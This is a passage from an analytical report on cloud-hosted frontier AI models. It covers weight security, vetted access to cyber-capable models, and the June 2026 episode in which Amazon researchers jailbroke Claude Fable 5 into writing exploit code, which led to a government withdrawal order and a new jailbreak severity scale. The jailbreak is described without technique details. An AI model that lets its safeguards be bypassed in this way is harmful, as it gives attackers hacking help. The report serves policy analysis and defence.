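Anthropic's narrower aim is easier to defend than its wording. Karnofsky was mainly worried about individuals or small groups of terrorists, and a cloud company is unlikely to steal weights for them. Amazon and Google would also endanger their large investments in Anthropic if they were caught stealing weights. These reasons become weaker as models get better at AI research, because a stolen model could then help a cloud company develop its own. Karnofsky accepted that the threat could matter more with more capable models.

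Habryka was least sure of his claim that hosting on Microsoft's servers had made the problem much worse. He relied on Microsoft's reputation for weaker data-centre security, and he inferred that the weights were on its servers because Claude was available in Foundry. That inference is unreliable because a model can be available in Foundry while running on Anthropic's infrastructure.

### What changed in 2026

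Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise this point. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and removed the list of attackers. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has no clause on the security of weights at cloud partners and doesn't specify whether their staff are insiders. It does require a senior officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

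Anthropic also changed the kind of promise it makes. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy required security measures for each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't implement them in time. In the new policy, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it presents stronger security as a recommendation for the whole industry, which it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following.

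In one of these recommendations, which covers models that can automate AI research, Anthropic says that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. Under such a regime, a cloud company that also develops AI, such as Google, could host Claude without Anthropic having to defend the weights against it. No such regime existed when Anthropic wrote this, so the recommendation doesn't resolve the present problem.

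An outsider would now find it harder to make Habryka's accusation, because the policy has no list of attackers to compare with Anthropic's practice. Anthropic was more candid in one respect in its February Risk Report, where it said that stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would require security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". But it did not say whether a cloud company's employee could be such an insider.

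A later incident shows that people at outside companies can be a weakness, though it involved neither a cloud platform nor stolen weights. The Next Web reported that a few contractors at data-labelling companies obtained an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and ended it the same day.

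### RAND's levels as a yardstick

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* for RAND, an American research organisation. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company, the report identifies 38 ways of attacking a developer's weights and estimates which kinds of attackers could use each. It then defines five security levels, from SL1 to SL5. The examples in the last column illustrate how such attacks might look at a cloud company.

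| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example at a cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Someone tries leaked passwords on a login page |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | A gang sends false login pages to thousands of employees |
| SL3 | Organised crime and insiders | A gang bribes a data-centre technician |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their ordinary operations | A spy agency breaks into an engineer's account |
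| SL5 | The same groups when the weights are a top priority | A spy agency tampers with chips before delivery |

RAND's SL3 standard is meant to reduce the risk from insiders, but Anthropic's similarly named ASL-3 does not cover insiders with access to the systems that process weights. The bribed technician is therefore a more useful test than Habryka's executive. Bribery requires only one weak employee, while a theft ordered by the head of a cloud company would require a conspiracy. On Karnofsky's reading, ASL-3 did not promise protection from the technician either, although Mantle or other controls might stop the theft.

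Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could substitute for scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, and for those that can automate AI research. Developers do not publicly state which level they meet, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. Any such statement would need to cover the cloud companies too, because if a developer meets SL4 but its host meets only SL2, a thief can target the host.

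AWS's deployment accounts hold the developer's secret inference and training software as well as the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the levels to the methods that improve AI systems, and notes that source code can contain this knowledge. A copied program could therefore help a competitor even if the weights stayed safe.

### What an auditor would need to see

An auditor couldn't assign a level from the companies' public descriptions. To judge the copies of Claude on Bedrock, for example, an auditor would need at least this evidence:

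1. A complete inventory of the copies, including backups and test systems, with the company that controls each one.
2. The number of people at AWS and Anthropic who can approve software, use decryption keys or enter the relevant rooms, and whether any of them can act alone.
3. The source code of the approved software, and attestation records showing that the machines run that code and nothing else.
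4. Entry logs and camera records that the data centre's own managers can't alter. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had these.
5. The results of attempted thefts, in which testers try to remove a harmless file as large as the weights. One test should give them a technician's access, and another should give them an executive's cooperation.

The last item matters most because the first four show only that controls exist. If the testers got the file out, the time AWS took to notice would show how well the speed limits and monitoring worked.

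Anthropic's 2025 policy called for plans that included independent testing by expert attackers and sample checks of whether controls worked. The 2026 policy relies more on outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. It requires a full review only when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one, or when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, not whether those procedures kept the weights safe.

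Neither kind of review gives an auditor the right to enter a cloud company's data centre or read its code. AWS would have to agree to such access, and a developer would do best to ask for it before delivering the weights.

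## Who decides which customers get the most capable models?

Anthropic sells Claude Fable to anyone but sells Claude Mythos only to customers it has vetted. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for its cybersecurity models. Both schemes are examples of *trusted access*, in which vetted customers get a more capable or less restricted model than the public does.

The companies vet customers to get evidence about who is asking, because the text of a request often doesn't show whether it is dangerous. When AWS (2026) began selling OpenAI's restricted models, it pointed out that a request to reproduce a software flaw looks the same from a defender as from an attacker, so general-purpose models decline it.

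### Four decisions behind one approval

Suppose the hospital software firm wants its security team to attack a test copy of its product to find flaws before criminals do. Four decisions determine whether it can use the strongest models for this.

1. **The developer's release tier.** Anthropic decides which tasks the public version will perform. Fable 5.2's classifiers block penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).
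2. **The platform's account checks.** The firm needs an AWS account in good standing, and AWS may add a list of its own. It limited an early Mythos model to an "initial allow-list of organizations", according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).
3. **The country.** Developers sell only in countries they support. For its restricted models, Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, according to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.
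4. **Government orders.** A government can override the other decisions. After the June export-control order, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations once the US government had approved, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

OpenAI warns that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access to its restricted models.

### Mythos, from chosen partners to open applications

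At first, Anthropic mostly chose the customers itself. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to 11 named partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). This gave access to organisations where a successful attack would do the most damage, but left out smaller companies, however trustworthy.

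Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that such programmes let AI companies help decide which defenders can compete. The concern is reasonable because the first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, and by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, by Anthropic's count. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place to run large projects of this kind.

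On 6 October, Anthropic opened access to applicants through an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Every tier includes Mythos, and the tier determines how far Anthropic relaxes the model's safeguards. As of 2 December, an independent researcher with a paid plan and a government photo ID could apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two days.

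Red Team Access requires more evidence. A company with its own testing team must name the team's leader, prove that it has a security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. It must also attest to controls such as background checks and company-managed devices. Anthropic can check a certificate in a public register, but it seems to rely on the applicant's word for some of these controls.

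The highest tier, Specialized Access, covers tests of systems such as power grids and those that transfer money between banks. Anthropic reviews requests for this tier with the US government. It moved existing Glasswing members into the tier without making them reapply for current models.

Approval may not be enough for customers on the cloud platforms. Anthropic requires human review of automated safety alerts by default and says that Bedrock doesn't yet support it. So until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards becomes generally available, only Bedrock customers with an exemption from data retention can use the programme. Oddly, this means that the Bedrock customers who can get weaker safeguards are the ones whose prompts AWS doesn't keep. Anthropic's claim that Bedrock doesn't support human review is also hard to reconcile with AWS's statement that its staff may review Fable traffic, although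 Anthropic may mean a narrower kind of review.

Google's own Claude service instead requires an approved customer to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses. A bank that chose this service to keep its prompts away from Anthropic would have to share those it uses for security work.

The hospital firm could use Claude Platform on AWS, which offers all three tiers. That service lacks the health-data certifications the firm needs for patient notes, but this matters less if the test copy contains no real patient data.

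### Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI introduced two tiers in August 2026. *Daybreak Blue* gives approved customers general-purpose models with fewer restrictions on defensive security work, and *Daybreak Red* adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity. Both reached Bedrock a day after launch, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026).

To use either tier on Bedrock, a company goes through these steps, which combine AWS's instructions with those in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*:

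1. An administrator applies to OpenAI and describes the security work.
2. Persona, an identity-checking company, verifies the business.
3. OpenAI checks whether the company is eligible and suitable, and approves it for Blue, Red or both.
4. The company asks its AWS account team to open the models on Bedrock.

AWS therefore controls a second gate, but its announcement gives no criteria beyond OpenAI's approval.

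The tiers differ greatly on the most sensitive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with normal safeguards and 2.0 per cent under Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0 per cent under Red. Blue removes the filters around Sol, but Sol's training still makes it refuse. The test covers only advanced requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence.

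Red's main benefit is fewer refusals, and the gain in skill is less consistent. GPT-5.6 Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks, but did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, sometimes because its reports were too short.

OpenAI has since reserved more for Red. At the end of November, Blue still reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but customers needed Red to get fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. On 1 December, OpenAI (2026) announced that eligible AWS customers could use GPT-6 Cyber through Red. On OpenAI's own service, customers need an approval separate from Red to use this model.

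| Tier | Who may apply | Who vets | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Anthropic | Malware analysis, incident response and confirming flaws |
| Claude: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Anthropic | Authorised penetration testing and writing attack code |
| Claude: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Anthropic, with the US government | High-risk tests of critical infrastructure |
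| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | OpenAI, with Persona checking businesses | Fewer refusals on some general-purpose models |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses and other large organisations | OpenAI, with Persona checking businesses | Cybersecurity models, and fewer refusals on newer general-purpose models |

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a customer's access if it sees activity that violates its policies. Bedrock customers link their AWS account to Anthropic's portal and turn on their tier there, so Anthropic can presumably remove the tier without asking AWS. OpenAI's two guides to Daybreak set limits on use but don't give a procedure for withdrawing approval. AWS can suspend an account that uses either company's models, under the terms described earlier.

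### How much does vetting have to achieve?

The earlier calculation about Enterprise Frontier Safeguards assumed that vetting cuts the odds that a customer is an attacker from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. Bayes' rule shows how strict the checks must be:

odds after approval = odds among applicants × (share of attackers who pass ÷ share of honest applicants who pass)

If 90 per cent of honest applicants pass, no more than 0.9 per cent of attackers can pass. But trusted access also attracts attackers, because it removes the refusals that hinder them. If an attacker is 20 times as likely to apply as an ordinary customer, the odds that an applicant is an attacker start at 20 in 100,000. The same checks then reduce those odds only to 1 in 500,000.

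A determined attacker could meet some of the requirements. A small testing firm that lacks the accreditation Anthropic prefers can qualify for Red Team Access with a company registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. A state-backed group could set up such a company and wait a year. An ordinary criminal would have more trouble providing the certified testers.

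Both companies also set security conditions to guard against stolen credentials. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses the customer has listed.

### The customer who resells access

Suppose the hospital firm gets Red Team Access and builds a security scanner that hospitals can direct themselves. Anthropic has vetted the firm, but hospital employees can now instruct the model, and so can anyone who steals their passwords.

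Anthropic's approval covers only the firm's own code, products and infrastructure. The firm needs separate approval for each outside service. It could apply to run a *managed service*, in which its staff use Claude and give hospitals a finished report, or to sell a defensive product that doesn't let customers direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products like the scanner, whose users can write their own prompts.

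OpenAI is stricter and bans Daybreak customers from reselling access, passing on outsiders' requests or building the models into products for others. It refers companies that want to do any of these to a separate partner programme.

A dishonest reseller could be hard to catch, because it knows who its users are but AWS and the developer may see only one account. Anthropic's limit of 75 users applies to the people a firm signs up, but one of them could relay requests from hundreds of others. OpenAI's address list has the same weakness, because relayed requests can all come from the firm's own server. A sudden rise in the bill would be a clue, but a security team working through a large set of flaws could cause one too.

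Anthropic's security product, Claude Security, relies on limiting what customers can do. Claude Enterprise customers can use it to scan code with Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme, Help Net Security reported. This may be safer than giving them direct access to Mythos, but it also gives Anthropic a commercial advantage, because a rival that wants relaxed safeguards to build a similar scanner must ask Anthropic for permission.

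### Could cloud companies do the vetting?

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed a formal role for cloud companies in AI regulation. They compared these companies with banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and act against illicit payments. Under the proposal, cloud companies would secure AI systems, record how customers use computing power, verify who those customers are and what they are doing, and restrict access for those who break the rules.

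The proposal is mainly about customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model or run one at scale. It excludes services that sell access to ready-made models, such as Bedrock, though according to a footnote the same functions could help governments regulate those services. Some of the functions would suit that purpose better than others.

| Function | For rented computing power | For a service such as Bedrock |
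|---|---|---|
| Secure | Protect the renter's model from theft | Carries over: protect the developer's model |
| Keep records | Record how much computing each customer uses | Carries over poorly: a harmful request may need very little computing |
| Verify | Check identity and whether the customer is training a large model | Identity checks carry over; the platform already knows which model it is running |
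| Enforce | Cut off computing power | Carries over: block one request or suspend one account |

Record-keeping is the difficult part. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies can protect privacy because they need only billing and hardware data to distinguish training from inference and measure the scale of each. But a provider can't use these data to tell a defender from an attacker who sends Claude the same number of requests. Telling them apart usually requires reading prompts, which revives the dispute over data retention. To limit its burden, the proposal also covers only a few very large users, but a small account could misuse Claude with a few dozen requests.

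The United States began to introduce part of this scheme in 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. The proposal drew on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A 2021 order also supported the identification rule, so the revocation didn't by itself end the proposal. Its status in late 2026 is unclear, and a proposed rule doesn't bind anyone until the department makes it final. Even then, it wouldn't cover American attackers or require cloud companies to report a foreign attacker who used Claude without training a model.

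Cloud companies have useful information even without such a law. AWS may have billed the hospital firm for years, and may know which company pays, where it operates and whether AWS has suspended it before. AWS also sells models from several developers, so it could notice when a customer Anthropic had rejected switched to another developer's model. But a record of paid bills is weak evidence of good intentions, since a front company can pay its bills too.

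The developer knows more about the danger because it has tested what its model can do without safeguards. It can therefore judge whether a task needs a certified testing team or only a verified person. It can also connect a customer's accounts across clouds. Anthropic's portal, for example, lets one organisation link its AWS, Google and Azure accounts, which could help Anthropic detect an attacker who spreads requests among them.

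Developers should therefore set the standard for each tier, and platforms should confirm what they already know about the applicant. The published procedures make little use of that knowledge. A cloud customer applying to Anthropic runs a command to prove that it controls its account, then gives Anthropic separate evidence of its identity. With the customer's consent, AWS could also confirm the account's age, its legal owner and any past suspension.

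### When a government objects to the developer

In 2026, the Trump administration's Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, took action against Anthropic as a federal supplier. Microsoft, Google and Amazon treated the action as a limit on defence work and said they would keep offering Claude to customers for other work, according to *Microsoft, Google, Amazon say Anthropic Claude remains available to non-defense customers*, a rewritten version of a TechCrunch report.

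According to the article, cloud distribution protects customers from such disputes because their contracts are with the cloud company. This is doubtful in Microsoft Foundry, where Anthropic both sells and operates the model. Customers on Bedrock are better protected because AWS runs the model, but they still lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the June export order. A cloud company can keep selling a model when a government department rejects the developer as a supplier, but it has much less freedom when an order restricts the model itself.

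It is unclear whether the department's restrictions still applied in late 2026. Anthropic's work with the US government on Specialized Access shows that the two cooperate on cybersecurity, but the supplier dispute may still be unresolved. A defence contractor that uses Claude in other parts of its business would need to check the current terms of its government contracts, because the cloud companies' assurances covered only work outside defence.

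## What happened when a cloud partner found a flaw in a model's safeguards?

In a test, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told US officials about it on a Thursday, and by Friday night the June export order had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone.

### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released its Fable model to the public and its Mythos model to vetted partners on 9 June 2026. It had told the US government about Fable's release several times and heard no objection, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

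Amazon's researchers then got Fable to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how a flaw could be exploited. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). Two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon described what the company did next. On 11 June, chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him. Unnamed sources also told Axios that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

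On 12 June, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as requests arrived, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m.

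On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it to some US organisations. Fable stayed offline until the Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

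### How serious was the finding?

US officials maintained that the jailbreak exposed dangerous hacking abilities. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said publicly that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The most alarming claim, that a Chinese-linked group may have already used the jailbreak, has the weakest support. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government suspected this, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access with it.

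In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, but did not present its results.

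On 12 June, Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor flaws that were already known. It first mentioned exploit code on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then it had repeated the tasks on less capable models. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

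Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had allowed only routine defensive work, which Fable's safeguards block as a precaution. But the exploit code is hard to describe as routine defense. In a later post, Anthropic sorted security tasks into four risk categories and put exploit development in the second most dangerous, which Fable is supposed to block. The safeguards therefore seem to have failed at part of their job, even if an attacker would have gained little from it.

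Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it. She thought the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask. She is an outside expert, but she got the report from Anthropic. Former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos organised an open letter against the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models can find flaws and write working exploits, but argued that other models can too (iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*).

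Amazon did not publicly rate the flaw. It said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of what Amazon's researchers obtained. There is less evidence about what a more determined attacker could have obtained by the same method. To find out, testers would have to try the method on tasks that only Mythos can do. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the retests it describes cover only the tasks in Amazon's report.

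### What changed before Fable returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the classifier blocks. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

A 1 per cent failure rate can matter if an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says the answers that still get through lack the detail an attacker would need. Repeated attempts also give its monitoring more to detect.

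According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the ones in place when the order arrived, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Amazon's AI Red Team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, worked with Anthropic on the improvements. AWS said it believed the result gave adversaries no significant new security capabilities, but it published no test results.

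AWS also praised Anthropic's "SLAs" for reported problems. A service-level agreement normally sets a deadline. Anthropic promised that a team would watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and said it would notify the government "quickly" of significant jailbreaks. For the most severe ones, it would start limiting the damage immediately after confirming their severity. It set no deadline in hours and did not limit how long that confirmation could take.

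### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic also published an early draft of a *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but may not lower it. If they give the first criterion, capability gain, a zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

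The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed four criteria of its own on 26 June in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). The two lists overlap on three points.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous are the abilities it unlocks, compared with what attackers already have? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of task does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
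| How easily can others get the technique? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion |
| Does it work in long conversations and on long tasks by agents? | No separate criterion | Depth |

Capability gain depends on when assessors measure it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model discover the flaw that month would have scored well above zero, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

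Based on Anthropic's own retests, Amazon's finding would probably score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. The government evidently thought the gain was larger. Under the scale, much of their disagreement would have come down to what attackers could already do without the jailbreak, which both sides could test.

How large the model's gain appears depends on which tools the assessor compares it with, and a developer has a reason to choose ones that make the gain look small. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell models too, so their help doesn't remove this conflict of interest. CNAS proposes that the government make the assessment, which would reduce the commercial bias. But the administration had been in a separate dispute with Anthropic for months over military uses of Claude. Sacks denied any connection, but an agency's assessment would be more credible if the agency published its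 tests.

### Amazon's conflicting interests

Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so a fall in Anthropic's value would hurt Amazon. AWS earned money from hosting Fable, but an attack launched through Bedrock could damage its reputation. AWS also had early access to Mythos as a tester through Project Glasswing. Amazon competed with Anthropic too. It develops the Nova models and offers them on Bedrock alongside Claude, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

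Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) described the warning as an investor's conflict of interest with no established precedent. The conflict is real, but there is little evidence that Amazon set out to harm a rival. According to Nolan, Amazon told Anthropic first. Amazon also had a large investment to lose, and its Nova models stood to gain little because customers who lost Fable could still use Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models.

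The greater danger is probably that a platform will keep quiet about a flaw. A company that owns shares in a developer and earns money from its models has strong reasons to play it down. Penalising partners for reporting flaws would strengthen those reasons. It would be better to require a platform to declare its interests with each report, and to have someone without a stake reproduce the finding.

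Amazon's assessment of the repair calls for the same caution, because AWS endorsed the new safeguards while announcing Fable's return to Bedrock, a product it was about to sell. Amazon's safety framework for frontier models covers the models Amazon develops, so it doesn't assure customers about how the company will handle a flaw in another developer's model.

### Whom should a platform tell first?

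A platform should tell the developer first, because the developer can retrain the classifiers and check whether the same flaw affects its other services. Amazon appears to have told Anthropic first, but Anthropic had little time to respond, since Fable had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent.

One reason to tell the government almost at once is that people may already be using the jailbreak, and another is that a developer may underrate a flaw that would be expensive to fix. Whether Jassy acted too soon also depends partly on who started the conversation. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, in which case Amazon was answering a request.

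Either way, a chief executive's conversation with the Treasury Secretary was a poor route for the report, because it doesn't give technical staff a chance to reproduce a result before senior officials form a view. CNAS recommends a standing process, run by CAISI and the National Security Agency, to receive reports, reproduce the jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and inform the rest of the government. A platform could then report a serious flaw through this process on the same day it tells the developer. For a minor flaw, it could give the developer time to fix it first.

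AWS could also have stopped serving Fable on its own Bedrock service, but it withdrew the model only on 12 June, at Anthropic's request. If Amazon thought the danger was urgent, pausing its own sales would have been a more direct step than calling officials in Washington. Otherwise, it should have made clear to those officials that it did not consider the danger urgent.

### Which tools existed, and which were missing?

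In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams described five kinds of correction developers could make when a model proves dangerous after release, from restricting particular users to shutting the model down completely. They advised developers to choose according to the threat. In June 2026, Anthropic and the government used the broadest correction first.

| Correction | Use in the Fable episode |
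|---|---|
| Restrict some users | Failed on 12 June because Anthropic couldn't check nationality; worked for Mythos 5 on 26 June |
| Limit how often people can use the model | Not in the published response |
| Restrict capabilities or features | The new classifier, ready by 30 June |
| Restrict kinds of use | Fable already blocked many security tasks |
| Shut the model down | Applied to every user on 12 June |

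Mythos could return first because Anthropic already knew which organisations were using it. Fable had been on general sale, and Anthropic had no comparable list of people it could safely readmit. A developer that verified at least its business customers could cut off fewer customers next time, although the checks would take time and require collecting more personal data.

Temporarily restricting Fable's capabilities might also have kept it available for other work. Anthropic can adjust how cautiously its classifiers treat security requests, so it could have sent nearly all such requests to Opus 4.8 while it trained the new classifier. This might not have worked, because the jailbreak had got past the existing classifiers. Anthropic has not said whether it offered the government this option.

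O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 framework divides a response into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Execution was quick. Fable was offline less than five hours after the order arrived, because Anthropic and the platforms controlled every copy of the model. The framework recommends that developers keep such control and take care with partners that hold weights. Preparation was much weaker. The framework calls for agreed triggers, clear authority to decide, and fallback options for customers, but Anthropic and the government had not agreed how severe a jailbreak must be to justify a withdrawal, and the CJS draft still doesn't specify this.

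### Who should be able to withdraw a model?

The developer should be able to withdraw its model from every service, and a platform should be able to suspend it independently. Both can act within hours, but neither can be the only safeguard because each loses money when a model is withdrawn. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a company that withdraws a model as a precaution may fall behind less careful competitors.

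This is the best argument for a government power, which Anthropic itself supports if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. The June order did not follow such a process. It treated access to a model over the internet as an export, although the Commerce Department had earlier advised that remote use of cloud software generally isn't one, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Kessler confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said no such review was required.

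Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem. The order formally restricted only foreigners, but if the jailbreak was dangerous, an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, called the order "not well thought-out" and objected that it barred even Anthropic's British and Canadian employees from their work (Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*).

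It would be better to let a technical agency suspend a model immediately, but require it to provide written reasons and its test results to extend the suspension beyond a few days. The agency could still act in an emergency, and the developer would have something specific to fix or dispute. CNAS likewise recommends matching the response to the severity of the jailbreak, with options ranging from a patch to identity checks to ending public access. It doesn't specify how severe a jailbreak must be to justify each option, and it gives cloud platforms no separate role.

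### What are customers owed?

Customers lost access to Fable without warning. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Mayer Brown reported that one customer with employees in Canada sued the US government to overturn the order. Anthropic apologised and kept its other models running, which helped customers whose software could switch to one of them.

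In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer exempts safety-critical customers from a new restriction and contacts others it had missed about arranging a fallback. Fable's customers should get at least a prompt notice of which models are affected and which model can replace them. On Bedrock, AWS is best placed to send it because it knows which accounts use the model.

Customers also need to know what has changed when a model returns. After 1 July, Fable passed more harmless requests to Opus 4.8, so a customer that had tested Fable for a task could get answers from a different model. Anthropic promised to notify users when this happens, but a business would also need to know how often it happens in its own work. The hospital software firm from the earlier examples could measure this by running a fixed set of invented patient notes through Fable before and after each change. The firm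 could also run the same notes through Opus 4.8 to find out whether it could rely on that model during another suspension.

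## Who is answerable in law?

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and the contracts described earlier leave a software firm with little to claim from AWS or Anthropic. Legislation adds duties that these companies can't remove by agreement. An authority can give a company orders or fine it under *regulation*, even if nobody has suffered harm, and an injured person can claim compensation under *civil liability*.

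Regulators in Europe and the United States have put most duties on the company that trains a model, and very few on a platform that only hosts it.

### Roles under the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, separates models from systems. Claude is a *model*, and a program that uses Claude to draft discharge summaries is an *AI system*. Three roles matter here:

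- The *provider* of a general-purpose model develops it, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark.
- A *downstream provider* builds an AI system on a model, whether its own or another company's.
- A *deployer* uses an AI system in its professional work.

In the hospital example, Anthropic is the model's provider, the software firm is the downstream provider and the hospital is the deployer.

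The firm's and the hospital's duties depend on the system. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to identify themselves as automated, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stricter rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

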